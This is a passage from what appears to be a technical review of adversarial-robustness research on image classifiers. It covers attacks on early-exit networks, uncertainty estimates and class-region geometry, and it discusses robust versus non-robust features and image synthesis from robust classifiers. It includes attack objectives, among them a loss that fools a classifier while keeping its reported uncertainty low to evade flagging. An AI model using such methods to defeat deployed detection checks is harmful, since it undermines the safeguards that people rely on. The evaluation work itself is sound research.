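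Fort's other experiments give more direct evidence about the surroundings of a single image. He found a perturbation P such that adding P, 2P, 3P, 4P and 5P to an image of an aeroplane produced five different classes that he had chosen. Another perturbation, added to a picture of a bird, produced the class "nematode" at every multiple from 1 to 60, and the prediction then stayed the same up to about 160. He also optimised two perturbations together to control the predictions on a flat grid of 288 nearby images. Images classified as "laptop" spelled "AGI" and those classified as "turtle" formed the shape of a tortoise, on a background of images classified as "daisy".

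A linear classifier couldn't produce the lettering, because any point on a straight line between two inputs of one class would also belong to that class. The network's regions must therefore have more complicated shapes. But the separate letters may be connected outside the flat slice, so even they don't show how many separate regions there are.

### One image and several outputs

*Triple Wins* (Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2020) studies networks that can make several predictions for the same image, using extra output branches at intermediate layers. The network stops at the first branch that is confident enough, which saves computation on easy images. The paper measures confidence by entropy, which is low when one class has nearly all the probability and high when the probability is spread over many classes.

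An attacker only needs to fool the branch that gives the answer. Hu and colleagues define three attacks. A single attack maximises the loss of one branch, and may fail if the image leaves the network through another. An average attack maximises the mean loss over all branches. A max-average attack runs a single attack on each branch and keeps the perturbation that gives the highest mean loss.

One of their CIFAR-10 networks, based on a ResNet-38, has six side branches and a final output, so there are seven single attacks, one for each output, and nine attacks in all. They adversarially trained three versions of the network, each on perturbations from a different attack, and tested them with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255.

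| Attack used in training | Attack on final output | Attack on branch 2 | Average attack | Max-average attack | Lowest of all nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single, on final output | 42.74% | 5.58% | 9.14% | 7.15% | 5.58% |
| Average | 47.52% | 66.67% | 42.09% | 40.53% | 40.53% |
| Max-average | 49.82% | 63.11% | 43.32% | 43.43% | 43.32% |

In the first row, an evaluator who attacked only the final output would report 42.74% robust accuracy, but attacking the second branch reduces accuracy to 5.58%. Training on adversarial examples for the final output gave the early branches little protection, and an attacker could make images exit through one of them. Training on attacks computed using all the branches removed most of this weakness.

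Hu and colleagues compare the 43.32% in the last row with 42.29% for an ordinary adversarially trained ResNet-38, and conclude that the branched network is more robust and needs about 27% less computation. The lead is too small to show that it is more robust, because 43.32% is the lowest accuracy under any one of the nine attacks, and union accuracy over all nine could be more than a point lower. None of the three attacks directly includes the stopping rule in its objective. As with the router in Robust CurveMoE, an attack that did so might find further weaknesses.

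### Attacks on the label and the reported uncertainty

A classifier can also output an estimate of its uncertainty, so that a person or another system can take over when it is unsure. An attacker then benefits most from a wrong label with low uncertainty. Standard attacks can produce this even when they aren't designed to, because projected gradient descent keeps raising the loss after the label has changed and can make the classifier highly confident in the wrong class.

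*Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP* (2025) reports this effect for CLIP, which is trained on images and captions and can classify pictures without further training. On most of 16 datasets, three standard attacks with a budget of only 1/255 lowered the model's accuracy and also its entropy, which means it became more confident.

Other experiments found the reverse. They used Monte Carlo dropout, which runs a network many times with randomly chosen units switched off and measures how much the predictions vary. In *Uncertainty Quantification In Surface Landmines and UXO Classification Using MC Dropout* (2025), projected gradient descent raised the uncertainty for one misclassified image from 0.222 to 2.454, and to 5.614 with a larger budget. *Attribution Graphs and Causal Probing for Mechanistic Discovery and Bias Repair* (2025) also reports a sharp rise, for a classifier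 of facial attributes, and recommends the measure as a way to flag suspicious inputs. That recommendation is premature. The attacks tried only to change the prediction, and an attacker who knew about the check could maximise

L(f(x + δ), y) − λ u(x + δ),

where u is the reported uncertainty and λ sets how much the attacker cares about keeping it low.

The most systematic comparison is by Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt (2026), in *Robustness Meets Uncertainty*. They trained CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 networks with six existing adversarial training methods and a new one, and let each network reject the images with the highest entropy. Under AutoAttack, rejection worked poorly at strict error limits. To keep errors to 5% of the accepted images, networks trained with three of the strongest existing methods had to reject 74%, 77% and 82% of all CIFAR-10 images.

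The paper's main measure is AUGRC, the area under the generalised risk–coverage curve. The curve shows the share of all images that are both accepted and misclassified as the network accepts more images, starting with those it is most certain about. A lower area is better. Averaged over clean and attacked images, a recent method called IKL-AT was more accurate than ordinary adversarial training (69.90% against 68.05%) but had a slightly worse AUGRC (8.00 against 7.85).

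AUGRC also depends on accuracy, which makes it hard to see how well a network ranks its errors. If the ranking were perfect, the curve would stay at zero until the network had accepted every correct prediction, then rise in a straight line to the error rate e, giving an area of e²/2. Subtracting this from the reported AUGRC leaves the part that comes from imperfect ranking. The table shows this part for CIFAR-10 networks under AutoAttack, trained with the simplest of four schemes for varying the training images. AWP is an addition to training that also perturbs the network's weights, and EV-AT is the new method.

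| Training | Accuracy | AUGRC | With perfect ranking | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adversarial training | 51.63% | 12.32 | 11.70 | 0.62 |
| Ordinary, with AWP | 53.57% | 11.64 | 10.78 | 0.86 |
| TRADES, with AWP | 55.85% | 11.26 | 9.75 | 1.51 |
| IKL-AT | 56.18% | 11.27 | 9.60 | 1.67 |
| EV-AT | 55.38% | 10.70 | 9.95 | 0.75 |

Sournac and colleagues describe IKL-AT and TRADES with AWP as comparatively weak on AUGRC under attack, but in this setting the two have the lowest values of the six existing methods. Their broader claim still holds once we separate out accuracy, because the ranking of errors gets worse as robust accuracy rises among the four existing methods in the table.

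EV-AT is designed to protect the ranking directly. For each class, the network outputs an amount of evidence, and adding 1 gives α. A class's probability is its α divided by the sum of all the αs. With evidence of 8, 1 and 0 for three classes, the αs are 9, 2 and 1, and the probabilities are 75%, 17% and 8%. During training, the attacker looks for the perturbation that changes the logarithms of the αs most, whether or not the label changes, and the network learns to keep them stable.

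The new method has the best AUGRC in the table, but it beats ordinary adversarial training because of its higher accuracy, despite a slightly worse ranking. With AutoAugment, another scheme for varying the training images, its ranking is better, with a difference of 0.69 against 1.08. The special attack seems to contribute little. When Sournac and colleagues replaced it with one that maximises the ordinary classification loss, AUGRC averaged over clean and attacked images improved from 6.67 to 6.38, and accuracy fell only from 71.51% to 71.26%.

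The main tests used AutoAttack and projected gradient descent, which try to cause a wrong label but don't try to raise the classifier's confidence in it. An attacker who did both could make the ranking worse than it is in these figures, for EV-AT as well as for the older methods.

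## How much of image space a classifier assigns to each class

An attack on a photograph succeeds when the classifier assigns a wrong class to some image within the distance the attacker is allowed. Salvatore and colleagues propose that this happens so easily because the set of images assigned to each class extends in almost every direction, leaving no image far from any class. They call the mismatch between these sets and the smaller human ones "exponential misalignment", and argue that networks can't become fully robust until their sets shrink to something like the human ones. The supporting measurements are striking, but most depend heavily on where the search for samples began.

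### Drawing samples from a class

A network's perceptual manifold for a class c is the set of all images to which it gives that class a probability above some threshold p₀:

PM = { x in [0, 1]^D : p(c | x) > p₀ },

where D is the number of values in the image. For CIFAR-10, the threshold was 0.9. The term had an earlier meaning. Chung, Lee and Sompolinsky (2017), in *Classification and Geometry of General Perceptual Manifolds*, used it for the responses of a population of neurons to one object as its orientation, size or position changes.

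Salvatore and colleagues start each sample from noise, with every value drawn at random between 0 and 1. They then raise log p(c | x) by gradient ascent, as in a targeted attack but with no budget, and stop as soon as the probability passes the threshold.

### Two estimates of dimension

The participation ratio measures how many directions the samples vary in. If λ₁ to λ_D are the variances of the samples along their principal directions (the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix), then

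participation ratio = (λ₁ + … + λ_D)² / (λ₁² + … + λ_D²).

Variances of 1, 1 and 1 give 9/3 = 3, and variances of 1, 1 and 0 give 4/2 = 2. Variances of 8, 1 and 1 give 100/66, or about 1.5, because most of the variation lies along one direction.

The two-nearest-neighbour estimate uses distances between samples instead. In d dimensions, the number of samples within a small distance r of a point grows as r^d, so the chance that the second-nearest sample is more than μ times as far away as the nearest is μ^(−d). For example, the second-nearest is more than twice as far away a quarter of the time in two dimensions, but only about once in a thousand times in ten. The estimate is the d that best fits the ratios of these two distances across all samples. It is too low unless the number of samples grows exponentially with d, so for high-dimensional sets it is only a lower bound. On CIFAR-10 it was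 still rising at a million samples, whereas the participation ratio had levelled off.

The table compares samples from networks without adversarial training with ordinary photographs of the same classes.

| Network and class | Values per image | Participation ratio, samples | Participation ratio, photographs | Nearest-neighbour estimate, samples | Nearest-neighbour estimate, photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
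| WideResNet-28-10, CIFAR-10 classes | 3,072 | about 3,060 | about 10 | at least 500 | about 20 |
| CLIP, "a photo of a cat" | 3,072 | 2,650 | 10 | at least 412 | 21 |
| CLIP, scenes such as bedrooms | 150,528 | over 135,000 | about 20 | at least 3,450 | about 45 |
| ResNet-50, nine ImageNet classes | 150,528 | over 130,000 | about 20 | – | – |

CLIP has no fixed classes, so its rows use a different definition. It converts images and texts into lists of numbers and compares them by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists point in the same direction. The perceptual manifold of a text is the set of images whose similarity to it is at least 0.6. When Salvatore and colleagues also tried a string of random letters as the text, the dimensions were the same as for the bedrooms, and the samples looked like noise in both cases.

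### Why more dimensions can bring a set closer

A random point in a room is usually closer to a given partition wall than to a given taut wire, and closer to the wire than to a given nail. This is because the point can be separated from the wall in only one direction, from the wire in two, and from the nail in all three.

Salvatore and colleagues turn this into a formula by modelling a perceptual manifold as a filled ellipsoid with d dimensions, centred on a random point in the cube. In each direction, the squared difference between a random image and the centre averages 1/6. In the D − d directions where the ellipsoid has no extent, the whole gap remains. In the other d directions the ellipsoid covers some or all of it. If R is the root mean square of the ellipsoid's radii, the expected squared distance is about

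(D − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)².

For CIFAR-10, a set with very few dimensions is at a squared distance of about 512, the same as the average between two random noise images. With radii between 6 and 30, the distance falls to about 50 when the ellipsoid has all 3,072 dimensions. (The formula itself gives about 11, because it treats the ellipsoid as a sphere.)

The radii matter as much as the number of dimensions. A ball of radius 1 with all 3,072 dimensions would still be at a squared distance of about 468. Even a squared distance of 11 is large for an adversarial example, since the usual ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 allows a squared ℓ2 length of at most 3.0. The model therefore explains why a large, high-dimensional set is closer than a low-dimensional one, but the distance it predicts is still more than that budget allows.

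### The correlation across 18 networks

If the hypothesis is right, more robust networks should have lower-dimensional perceptual manifolds that lie further from any given image. Salvatore and colleagues tested both predictions on 18 CIFAR-10 networks with ℓ∞ robust accuracies from zero to above 70%. Both estimates of dimension fell as robust accuracy rose, and for the most robust networks the participation ratio was about 250 and the nearest-neighbour estimate about 150. The squared distance between the starting noise and the finished sample rose from almost zero to about 600. ImageNet networks showed the same pattern.

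The sampling has gaps because the search never reached the threshold for dogs in one network or for horses in the WideResNet-94-16, the leader on RobustBench. Some searches, mostly in the more robust networks, needed momentum or added noise, so the procedure wasn't the same for every search.

Participation ratios vary widely between classes within one network, and recognisable samples tend to come from the classes with low ratios. In a network with 71.07% robust accuracy, Salvatore and colleagues point to recognisable samples for horse, dog and deer, the classes with the lowest participation ratios (140, 133 and 80). In a network with 60.04% robust accuracy, the samples for dog (307) and horse (289) were recognisable. In a third network, with 43.21% robust accuracy, participation ratios ranged from 1,397 for dog to 3,016 for frog, and all the samples were unrecognisable. On ImageNet, samples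 from the lower-dimensional classes contained textures and parts of objects.

Samples from even the most robust networks don't vary the way photographs do. Their main directions of variation were only slightly closer to those of photographs than random directions would be. Relative to fine detail, their coarse patterns were stronger than in noise but weaker than in photographs.

### Samples that have hardly moved

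The standard networks confidently classify noise as "cat" after a tiny change, so the search ends close to where it began. Uniform noise varies equally in all 3,072 directions, so the samples the search produces must also vary almost equally in all of them, whatever the shape of the set of images that the network confidently classifies as "cat".

The reported values fit this explanation closely. For N images of untouched noise, the expected participation ratio is about D / (1 + D/N). With a million images, that is 3,063 at CIFAR-10 size and about 130,800 at ImageNet size, almost exactly the values reported for the standard networks. The ratio falls below D only because a finite sample varies slightly more in some directions than in others by chance. *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (2025) shows that this bias can be severe in small samples and proposes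 a correction. By a rough calculation, the nearest-neighbour estimate for a million CIFAR-sized noise images would be a little under 500, also close to the reported value. The variances of the standard networks' samples cluster around 0.1, near the variance of uniform noise, which is 1/12 (about 0.083) in every direction.

A different starting point would therefore give a very different dimension for the same network. If the samples again hardly moved, starting the search from images of a single random colour, which vary in only three directions, would give a participation ratio of about 3. Starting from photographs would give a ratio close to that of the photographs.

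In an appendix, Salvatore and colleagues also ran the search from photographs, to check that distances from noise are a fair guide to distances from real images. They were for the "truck" class, where distances from photographs were consistently slightly smaller and followed the same order across networks. This is good evidence that at least some measurements from noise apply to photographs. But the appendix reports only distances for these runs, and the short distances in standard networks imply that a dimension estimate from the same samples would have been low.

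The same reasoning could also explain the result for the nonsense prompt, since the text should make little difference if samples mostly keep the variation of their starting noise. The explanation is less complete for CLIP with small images, where the participation ratio of 2,650 is clearly below that of noise, so the search must have changed those samples more.

This also makes the two predictions hard to separate. A short search leaves the samples close to their starting points and as spread out as the noise, so low distance and high dimension occur together automatically. Adversarial training makes networks resist small changes, so a robust network should require a longer search under almost any theory of adversarial examples. Salvatore and colleagues argue that the rival theory, in which networks rely on predictive but fragile patterns, can't explain why robust networks compress the entire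 perceptual manifold. However, if a network ignores fragile patterns, the search can use only the sturdier ones, so it would have to change the noise more and the results would probably vary less.

### Dimension, volume and confidence

Strictly, all of these perceptual manifolds have 3,072 dimensions, including those of the most robust networks. A network's probabilities change continuously with the image, so any image above the threshold can be changed slightly in any direction and stay above it. The participation ratio of 250 describes how unevenly the samples are spread, not how many dimensions the set has.

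A high dimension does not imply a large volume. No image can have a probability above 0.9 for two classes, so the sets of images that exceed this threshold for each of the ten classes don't overlap, and on average each set occupies at most a tenth of the cube. Salvatore and colleagues' statement that a 3,060-dimensional manifold "fills up nearly all of image space" therefore can't be true of all ten classes at once. One could estimate a class's volume directly by measuring the share of random noise images that the network assigns to it with enough confidence.

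The set of images assigned to a class can be large and full-dimensional without being close to most images. Suppose a classifier used only one pixel value, predicting one class above 0.5 and another below. Each class would occupy half the cube, but an image with a value of 0 at that pixel would need a change of 0.5 to reach the other class, which is about sixteen times the usual ℓ∞ budget.

The threshold is also a problem because confidence can change without any change in robustness. Halving all of a network's scores lowers its confidence but changes none of its predictions, so its true robust accuracy stays the same. With two classes, halving a lead of 3 in the scores lowers the probability from 95% to 82%, which is below the threshold of 0.9, so the image would drop out of the perceptual manifold. Robust networks typically give only 60% to 70% confidence to the CIFAR-10 photographs they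 classify correctly, compared with 95% or more for standard ones. The threshold is therefore harder for the search to reach in a robust network, and some of the correlation may come from this difference. The threshold also leaves many correctly classified photographs outside the robust network's perceptual manifold. CLIP's threshold is stricter still, since matching photographs usually have a similarity of only about 0.3.

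An attack on a robust network can succeed by making a wrong class narrowly the most likely, without making the network confident in it. Changes with a squared length of at most 3.0 lower the WideResNet-94-16's accuracy by 20 points, while reaching the high-confidence sets of the most robust networks took a squared distance in the hundreds. The gap is very wide, although the larger figure is an upper bound because gradient ascent doesn't necessarily find the nearest point.

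### Photographs as a stand-in for human perception

The human side of the comparison uses photographs from a dataset, which are only a small part of the images people would call cats. People also recognise a cat in a drawing, or in a photograph with slight noise in every pixel. If researchers are right to assume that perturbations within the usual ℓ∞ budget don't change the class people see, the set of images people call cats includes a small cube around each cat photograph, and this cube has all 3,072 dimensions of image space.

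Such noise barely changes the participation ratio. If photographs had a variance of 1 in ten directions, adding noise with a variance of 0.0001 in the other 3,062 would raise the ratio only from 10 to 10.6. A fairer comparison would apply the same search to people, starting from noise and altering it only until they see a cat. Many of the resulting images would presumably show a faint cat with most of the noise still there, and their participation ratio could be far above 10.

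Human and machine perception still differ, since standard networks classify images that look like pure noise as "cat" with over 90% confidence and people don't. But the estimates of 10 and 3,060 come from different kinds of sample, so we can't use them to work out how much larger the network's set is, or to conclude that it is exponentially larger.

### Measurements from other starting points

Fort, Cubuk and colleagues (2022), in *What does a deep neural network confidently perceive?*, had earlier estimated a class's dimension without relying on the spread of samples. They took random flat slices through image space, each passing through a training image of a class other than the target, and used gradient descent to search within each slice for an image of the target class. Two flat sets in D dimensions generally meet if their dimensions add up to at least D, as a plane and a line do in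 three-dimensional space. So if the search typically reaches 50% probability for the target class only once the slice has d* dimensions, the effective dimension of that class is D − d*.

For a standard ResNet20 on CIFAR-10, every class had an effective dimension above 3,000, which agrees with the 2026 paper's figure. But contrary to the 2026 paper, networks that coped better with random noise and with 15 common corruptions had higher-dimensional classes. So did networks trained on more data and networks with wider layers. Fort and Ganguli, two of the earlier paper's authors, also wrote the 2026 paper, which doesn't cite the earlier one.

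The results don't strictly contradict each other, because Fort and colleagues tested corruptions rather than adversarial attacks. Their measure also depends on both a class's distance from the starting image and how large it looks from there. A class that fills half of space will meet almost any line, even if its edge is far from the photograph. Still, higher dimension clearly isn't associated with less robustness of every kind. Averaging the predictions of several networks lowered the effective dimension. This fits the 2026 hypothesis better, since Fort's multi-attacks also controlled fewer images when aimed at averaged networks.

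In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) found the shortest perturbation that caused an error on each of 100 CIFAR-10 test images, then the shortest one at right angles to it, and so on for up to 50 directions. The distance to the boundary grew slowly and smoothly as they added directions, and it was usually nearly as short along random mixtures of these directions as along the directions themselves. The perturbations were still hard to see at the 50th direction in the standard network, but became noticeable at about the 20th in the adversarially trained one.

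This is better evidence that adversarial examples fill large continuous regions near real images, because it doesn't start from noise. It supports only part of the hypothesis, though. Paiton and colleagues stopped at 50 directions because of the computation required, so the true number could be much higher, and the regions they measured can contain several wrong classes. They also found that adversarial training moves the boundary further away and makes it flatter, so more than one geometric property changes with robustness.

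We would need an intervention to show that lower dimension causes robustness. Nobody had trained any of the 18 networks to reduce the dimension of its perceptual manifolds, which makes the correlation more surprising but leaves the direction of causation open. Networks that become more robust without adversarial training would be a useful test. *Adversarial Vulnerability from On-Manifold Inseparability and Poor Off-Manifold Convergence* (Haldar et al., 2026) reports such a gain from longer training alone, and attributes vulnerability to incomplete learning in directions away from the training images. If the perceptual manifolds of such networks were still as high-dimensional after the longer training, measured at the same confidence and from the same starting images, then dimensional alignment wouldn't be necessary for that gain.

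## What optimising an image against a robust classifier produces

A targeted attack changes an image to raise the score of a chosen class, while keeping the change small enough that a person shouldn't notice it. If much larger changes are allowed, the same update can generate images, starting from a photograph or from noise. It can follow the gradient of a class score or of the activation of a single unit inside the network.

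When an image is optimised to raise a standard network's score for a chosen class, the score rises quickly, but the image usually still looks like the starting point, perhaps with noise or faint abstract patterns added. With an adversarially trained network, the image often comes to show a recognisable object of that class. Tsipras and colleagues noticed this while attacking robust networks. In *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) then used the effect to generate, repair and enlarge images with only a classifier.

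### One optimisation from start to finish

For ImageNet, Santurkar and colleagues adversarially trained a ResNet-50 against ℓ2 changes of up to 3. To make an image of class y, they minimise the loss

L(f(x), y), subject to ‖x − x₀‖₂ ≤ 40,

where x₀ is the starting image. The procedure is:

1. Shrink the training photographs of class y by a factor of four, and calculate the mean and covariance of their pixel values.
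2. Draw a random image from the normal distribution with this mean and covariance, and enlarge it to 224 by 224 pixels by copying each pixel into a block. This is x₀.
3. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the image and take a step of size 1 that lowers the loss.
4. If the image is now further than 40 from x₀, project it back to that distance.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for 60 rounds in total.

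An ℓ2 change of 40, spread evenly over all 150,528 values, moves each value by about 0.10, or 26 of the 255 steps in an 8-bit image. The training budget of 3 would move each value by only 2 steps. The method therefore relies on the network's gradients remaining useful for changes much larger than those it was trained to resist.

Some of the finished picture comes from x₀ rather than the classifier, because the mean and covariance already give x₀ the typical colours and rough layout of the class. The random draw of x₀ is also the only source of variety, since gradient descent from the same x₀ always ends at the same image.

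### Robust and non-robust features

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, proposed an account of what a standard network's gradient adds to an image. They define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 over the data. With two classes, y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it is correlated with the class:

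E[ y · f(x) ] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0.

It is robustly useful if the correlation survives the worst allowed perturbation of each image:

E[ min over allowed δ of y · f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0.

A useful, non-robust feature meets the first condition, with ρ clearly above zero, but an attacker can reduce its correlation with the class below zero.

The two-class problem that Tramèr and Boneh borrowed from Tsipras and colleagues contains an example of each. The table shows the correlations for its strong feature and for the sum of its 10,000 weak features, scaled to a variance of 1.

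| Feature | No attack | ℓ∞ budget 0.04 | ℓ1 budget 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong feature | 0.95 | 0.91 | −1.05 |
| Sum of weak features | 0.89 | −0.89 | 0.89 |

Each is robust under one norm but not the other, so a feature is robust only relative to a perturbation set.

Standard training rewards any useful feature, robust or not. Adversarial training penalises reliance on non-robust features, because the attack makes them evidence against the correct class. If a standard network's "dog" score depends partly on non-robust features, gradient ascent can raise the score by changing those features without making the image look like a dog.

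### Training networks on altered images

Ilyas and colleagues tested this account by building new training sets. In the first experiment, they took a CIFAR-10 network that they had adversarially trained with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5. Let g(x) be the activations of its last layer before the class scores. For each training image x, they started from a different, randomly chosen training image and changed it over 1,000 steps to minimise

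‖g(x_r) − g(x)‖₂.

The result, x_r, has nearly the same activations as x and keeps its label. Any other features come from the random starting image, so they are unrelated to the label. The researchers then trained a new network on these "robustified" images without adversarial examples. As a control, they built a second set of images by matching the activations of a standard network.

| Training images | Training method | No attack | ℓ2, 0.25 | ℓ2, 0.5 |
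|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | standard | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Original | adversarial | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Robustified | standard | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Robustified, starting from noise | standard | 84.10% | 48.27% | 29.40% |
| Control | standard | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

Changing only the images gave the new network some robustness, though less than a third of what adversarial training achieved at the 0.5 budget. To a person, the control images mostly resemble the random starting image, so their labels look wrong, but a network trained on them classified 87.68% of ordinary test images correctly.

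The second experiment used ordinary adversarial examples. Ilyas and colleagues perturbed each training image, by at most 0.5 in ℓ2 norm on CIFAR-10, until a standard network assigned it to a target class, and then gave it the target's label. In one version they chose the target at random, and in the other they always used the next class in the list, so every cat picture was labelled "deer". They also used Restricted ImageNet, which groups some ImageNet classes into nine broad ones such as dog, bird and insect.

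| Training set | CIFAR-10 test accuracy | Restricted ImageNet test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed, random target | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed, next class as target | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The test images were unperturbed and correctly labelled. A network that learned what a person sees in the "next class" images would call cats "deer" and get almost everything wrong. The actual accuracy was 43.7%, compared with 10% for guessing, so the tiny perturbations contained patterns that also occur in real photographs of the target class.

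### Features or bugs?

In August 2019, *Distill* published six comments on these experiments. In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) suspected that the perturbations also contained faint traces of robust features. He trained a linear classifier on the randomly relabelled images, using only ten features he could prove were robust, and it reached 23.5% accuracy on the CIFAR-10 test set. Goh compares this with a total accuracy of 88%, which matches the Restricted ImageNet result, but the CIFAR-10 total is 63.3%, so the possible leakage is a larger share than he implies. On the "next class" images, the same method scored 6.81%, below chance, so that version of the experiment is much stronger evidence for non-robust features.

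Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that other adversarial examples contain no such features. His attack lowers the loss of one network for the target class while also keeping the loss of ten other networks low for the correct class. In symbols, it minimises

L(f(x), target) + average over i of L(fᵢ(x), y).

Under ℓ∞, Nakkiran's method fooled the chosen network 98.6% of the time, but its examples fooled a newly trained network only 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for ordinary projected gradient descent. When he repeated the "next class" experiment with these examples, the new network classified 2.5% of ordinary test images correctly, compared with 23.7% for ordinary attacks in his repeat.

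He also constructed a problem in which non-robust features shouldn't arise. The classifier only has to tell nearly black images from nearly white ones, and a simple linear rule resists ℓ∞ changes of up to 0.9. But 10% of the training labels are wrong. A ResNet18 that had memorised the wrong labels failed on almost every test image after a change of 0.01, while one trained for a single pass through the data was robust, so the vulnerability here comes from overfitting.

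Nakkiran also considers the formal definition vacuous, because for every robust feature one can construct a non-robust one that differs from it only outside the real data. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge a related problem raised by Goh, that a useful robust feature plus a useless fragile one can count as useful and non-robust. They answer that a network relying on such mixtures would have failed in their relabelling experiments.

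Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues replied to all six comments on their original paper in *Discussion and Author Responses* (2019). They argue that fixing bugs in networks won't be enough, because some adversarial examples exploit patterns that do predict the class. They deny having claimed that every adversarial example is a feature, or that the dataset alone is responsible. Nakkiran's results are compatible with this position. They also support the team's explanation of why attacks transfer between networks, since the examples that taught a new network nothing were also the ones that didn't fool it. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) treats examples that exploit predictive patterns separately from those that don't.

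In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) questioned how useful non-robust features are. They built robust and non-robust versions of two datasets and trained networks on them using four methods, of which one was ordinary training with labels and three learned from the images alone. They then divided each network's accuracy by the accuracy the same method achieved on the original images. On CIFAR-10, the lowest ratio across the four methods was 0.791 for robust features and 0.307 for non-robust ones. On Tiny-ImageNet, a smaller relative of ImageNet, the lowest ratios were 0.672 and 0.134.

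Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one way of learning. They can't be tied to it only because they came from a network trained with labels, since the robust features did too and still worked with the other methods. But the classifiers in the 2019 experiments also learned from labels, so the finding doesn't change the conclusion about what those classifiers rely on. A bigger problem for the robustified images is that networks trained on them with labels showed only limited robustness under AutoAttack with an ℓ∞ budget, and those trained in the other ways showed hardly any. The 2019 figures were for ℓ2, so the different norm may explain part of the gap.

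### Recovering an image from its representation

The method that produced the robustified images can also show what information a network keeps about a picture. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, call the activations of the last layer before the class scores the representation, R(x). Starting from a source image x₁, they look for the change δ that minimises

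‖R(x₁ + δ) − R(x₂)‖₂

for some target image x₂. This is representation inversion. They used up to 10,000 steps of size 1 and a nominal ℓ2 budget of 1,000, which is no limit at all, since the opposite corners of the cube of ImageNet-sized images are only 388 apart.

With a standard ResNet-50, the search matches the target's representation almost exactly while the picture still looks like the source. Two images that look nothing alike can therefore give the last layer of the network nearly identical inputs. With a robust ResNet-50, the picture comes to resemble the target, whatever the source. The object, its colours and its pose are usually recognisable, though the match isn't exact.

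Engstrom and colleagues then limited how much the image could change. A small change brought the standard network's representation close to the target's, but the robust network's came close only when the limit was far larger than the training budget of 3. Resistance to small changes doesn't guarantee this result, because a network could resist every change of size 3 and still match the target's representation at size 10 with an image of noise. Even when the limit was too tight for a good match, visible traces of the target appeared in the image.

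Inversion also worked for images unlike any in the training data. The network trained on Restricted ImageNet, which has nine animal classes, gave recognisable reconstructions of objects from other ImageNet classes and of random kaleidoscope patterns. Its representation therefore keeps more information about an image than it needs to distinguish those nine classes.

For interpolation, the researchers mix two representations and search for an image that matches the mixture:

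minimise ‖ λR(x₁) + (1 − λ)R(x₂) − R(x) ‖₂, for values of λ from 0 to 1.

Averaging the pixels of two photographs gives a double exposure, with both objects faintly visible. The search for intermediate images starts from these double exposures. With the robust network, the resulting images change gradually from one object into the other without ghosting, whereas with a standard network they still look much like the double exposures.

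### Pictures that activate a single unit

In feature visualisation, the optimisation raises one entry (or unit) of the representation, R(x)ᵢ, instead of a class score. Engstrom and colleagues ran 200 steps of size 1 from photographs and from noise. With the standard ResNet-50, most of the resulting images looked meaningless or close to the starting point. With the robust ResNet-50, optimising a given unit produced the same recognisable pattern from different starting points. The researchers named one unit "long fish" and another "insect legs", and the test photographs that activated each unit most strongly showed the same things.

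Researchers can improve the pictures from a standard network by adding constraints, such as randomly shifting and rotating the image during optimisation. Engstrom and colleagues object that this makes it hard to tell what comes from the network and what comes from the constraints. They also found that pictures from a standard VGG16, an older convolutional network, were less recognisable with such constraints than pictures from the robust ResNet-50 without any. They judged all these images by eye and named the units themselves, so the comparison doesn't show whether the pictures help other people predict what a unit responds to.

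If the optimisation starts from a photograph and stops early, it adds a feature and leaves the rest of the scene in place. Engstrom and colleagues increased the activation of a chosen unit, stopping once it was more active than every other unit in the layer. This added stripes to various animals and objects, and red limbs to others.

Style transfer repaints a photograph in the style of a given painting by optimising an image so that some layers of a network respond as they do to the photograph and others as they do to the painting. In another of the *Distill* comments, Nakano showed that a robust ResNet does this well. Standard ResNets fail at it, but standard VGG networks don't, although their predictions are hardly more robust. Engstrom and colleagues found a likely reason by measuring how far a small perturbation can move each layer's output, relative to the typical distance between the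 outputs for two different images. VGG's first layers were almost as robust as those of the robust ResNet. Style transfer worked with these layers but failed with VGG's later, fragile ones. The robustness of the layer in the objective may therefore matter more for an optimised image than the robustness of the final prediction.

### Quality scores for generated images

Santurkar and colleagues evaluated their generated images with two standard scores, both based on the image classifier Inception. The Inception Score is high when Inception assigns each image to one class with high probability and the images together cover many classes. The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) compares the mean and covariance of Inception's internal activations on generated and real images, and a lower FID is better. BigGAN, then the leading image generator, was trained to produce images that a second network would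 classify as real, while that network was trained to separate them from real images.

| Images | Inception Score, CIFAR-10 | Inception Score, ImageNet | FID, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real training images | 11.2 | 331.9 | – |
| BigGAN | 9.22 | 233.1 | 7.4 |
| Robust classifier | 7.5 | 259.0 | 36.0 |

On ImageNet, the robust classifier gets a better Inception Score than BigGAN but a much worse FID. The FID is the fairer test because, as Santurkar and colleagues point out, their images are in effect adversarial examples. These can transfer to the Inception network and make it overconfident, which raises the Inception Score without improving the images. Still, an FID of 36.0 is respectable for a network that was trained only to classify and that labels just 45% of ImageNet photographs correctly.

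Inpainting fills in a missing part of a photograph. If m is 1 in the damaged region and 0 elsewhere, the optimisation minimises

L(f(x′), y) + λ ‖(x − x′) ⊙ (1 − m)‖₂,

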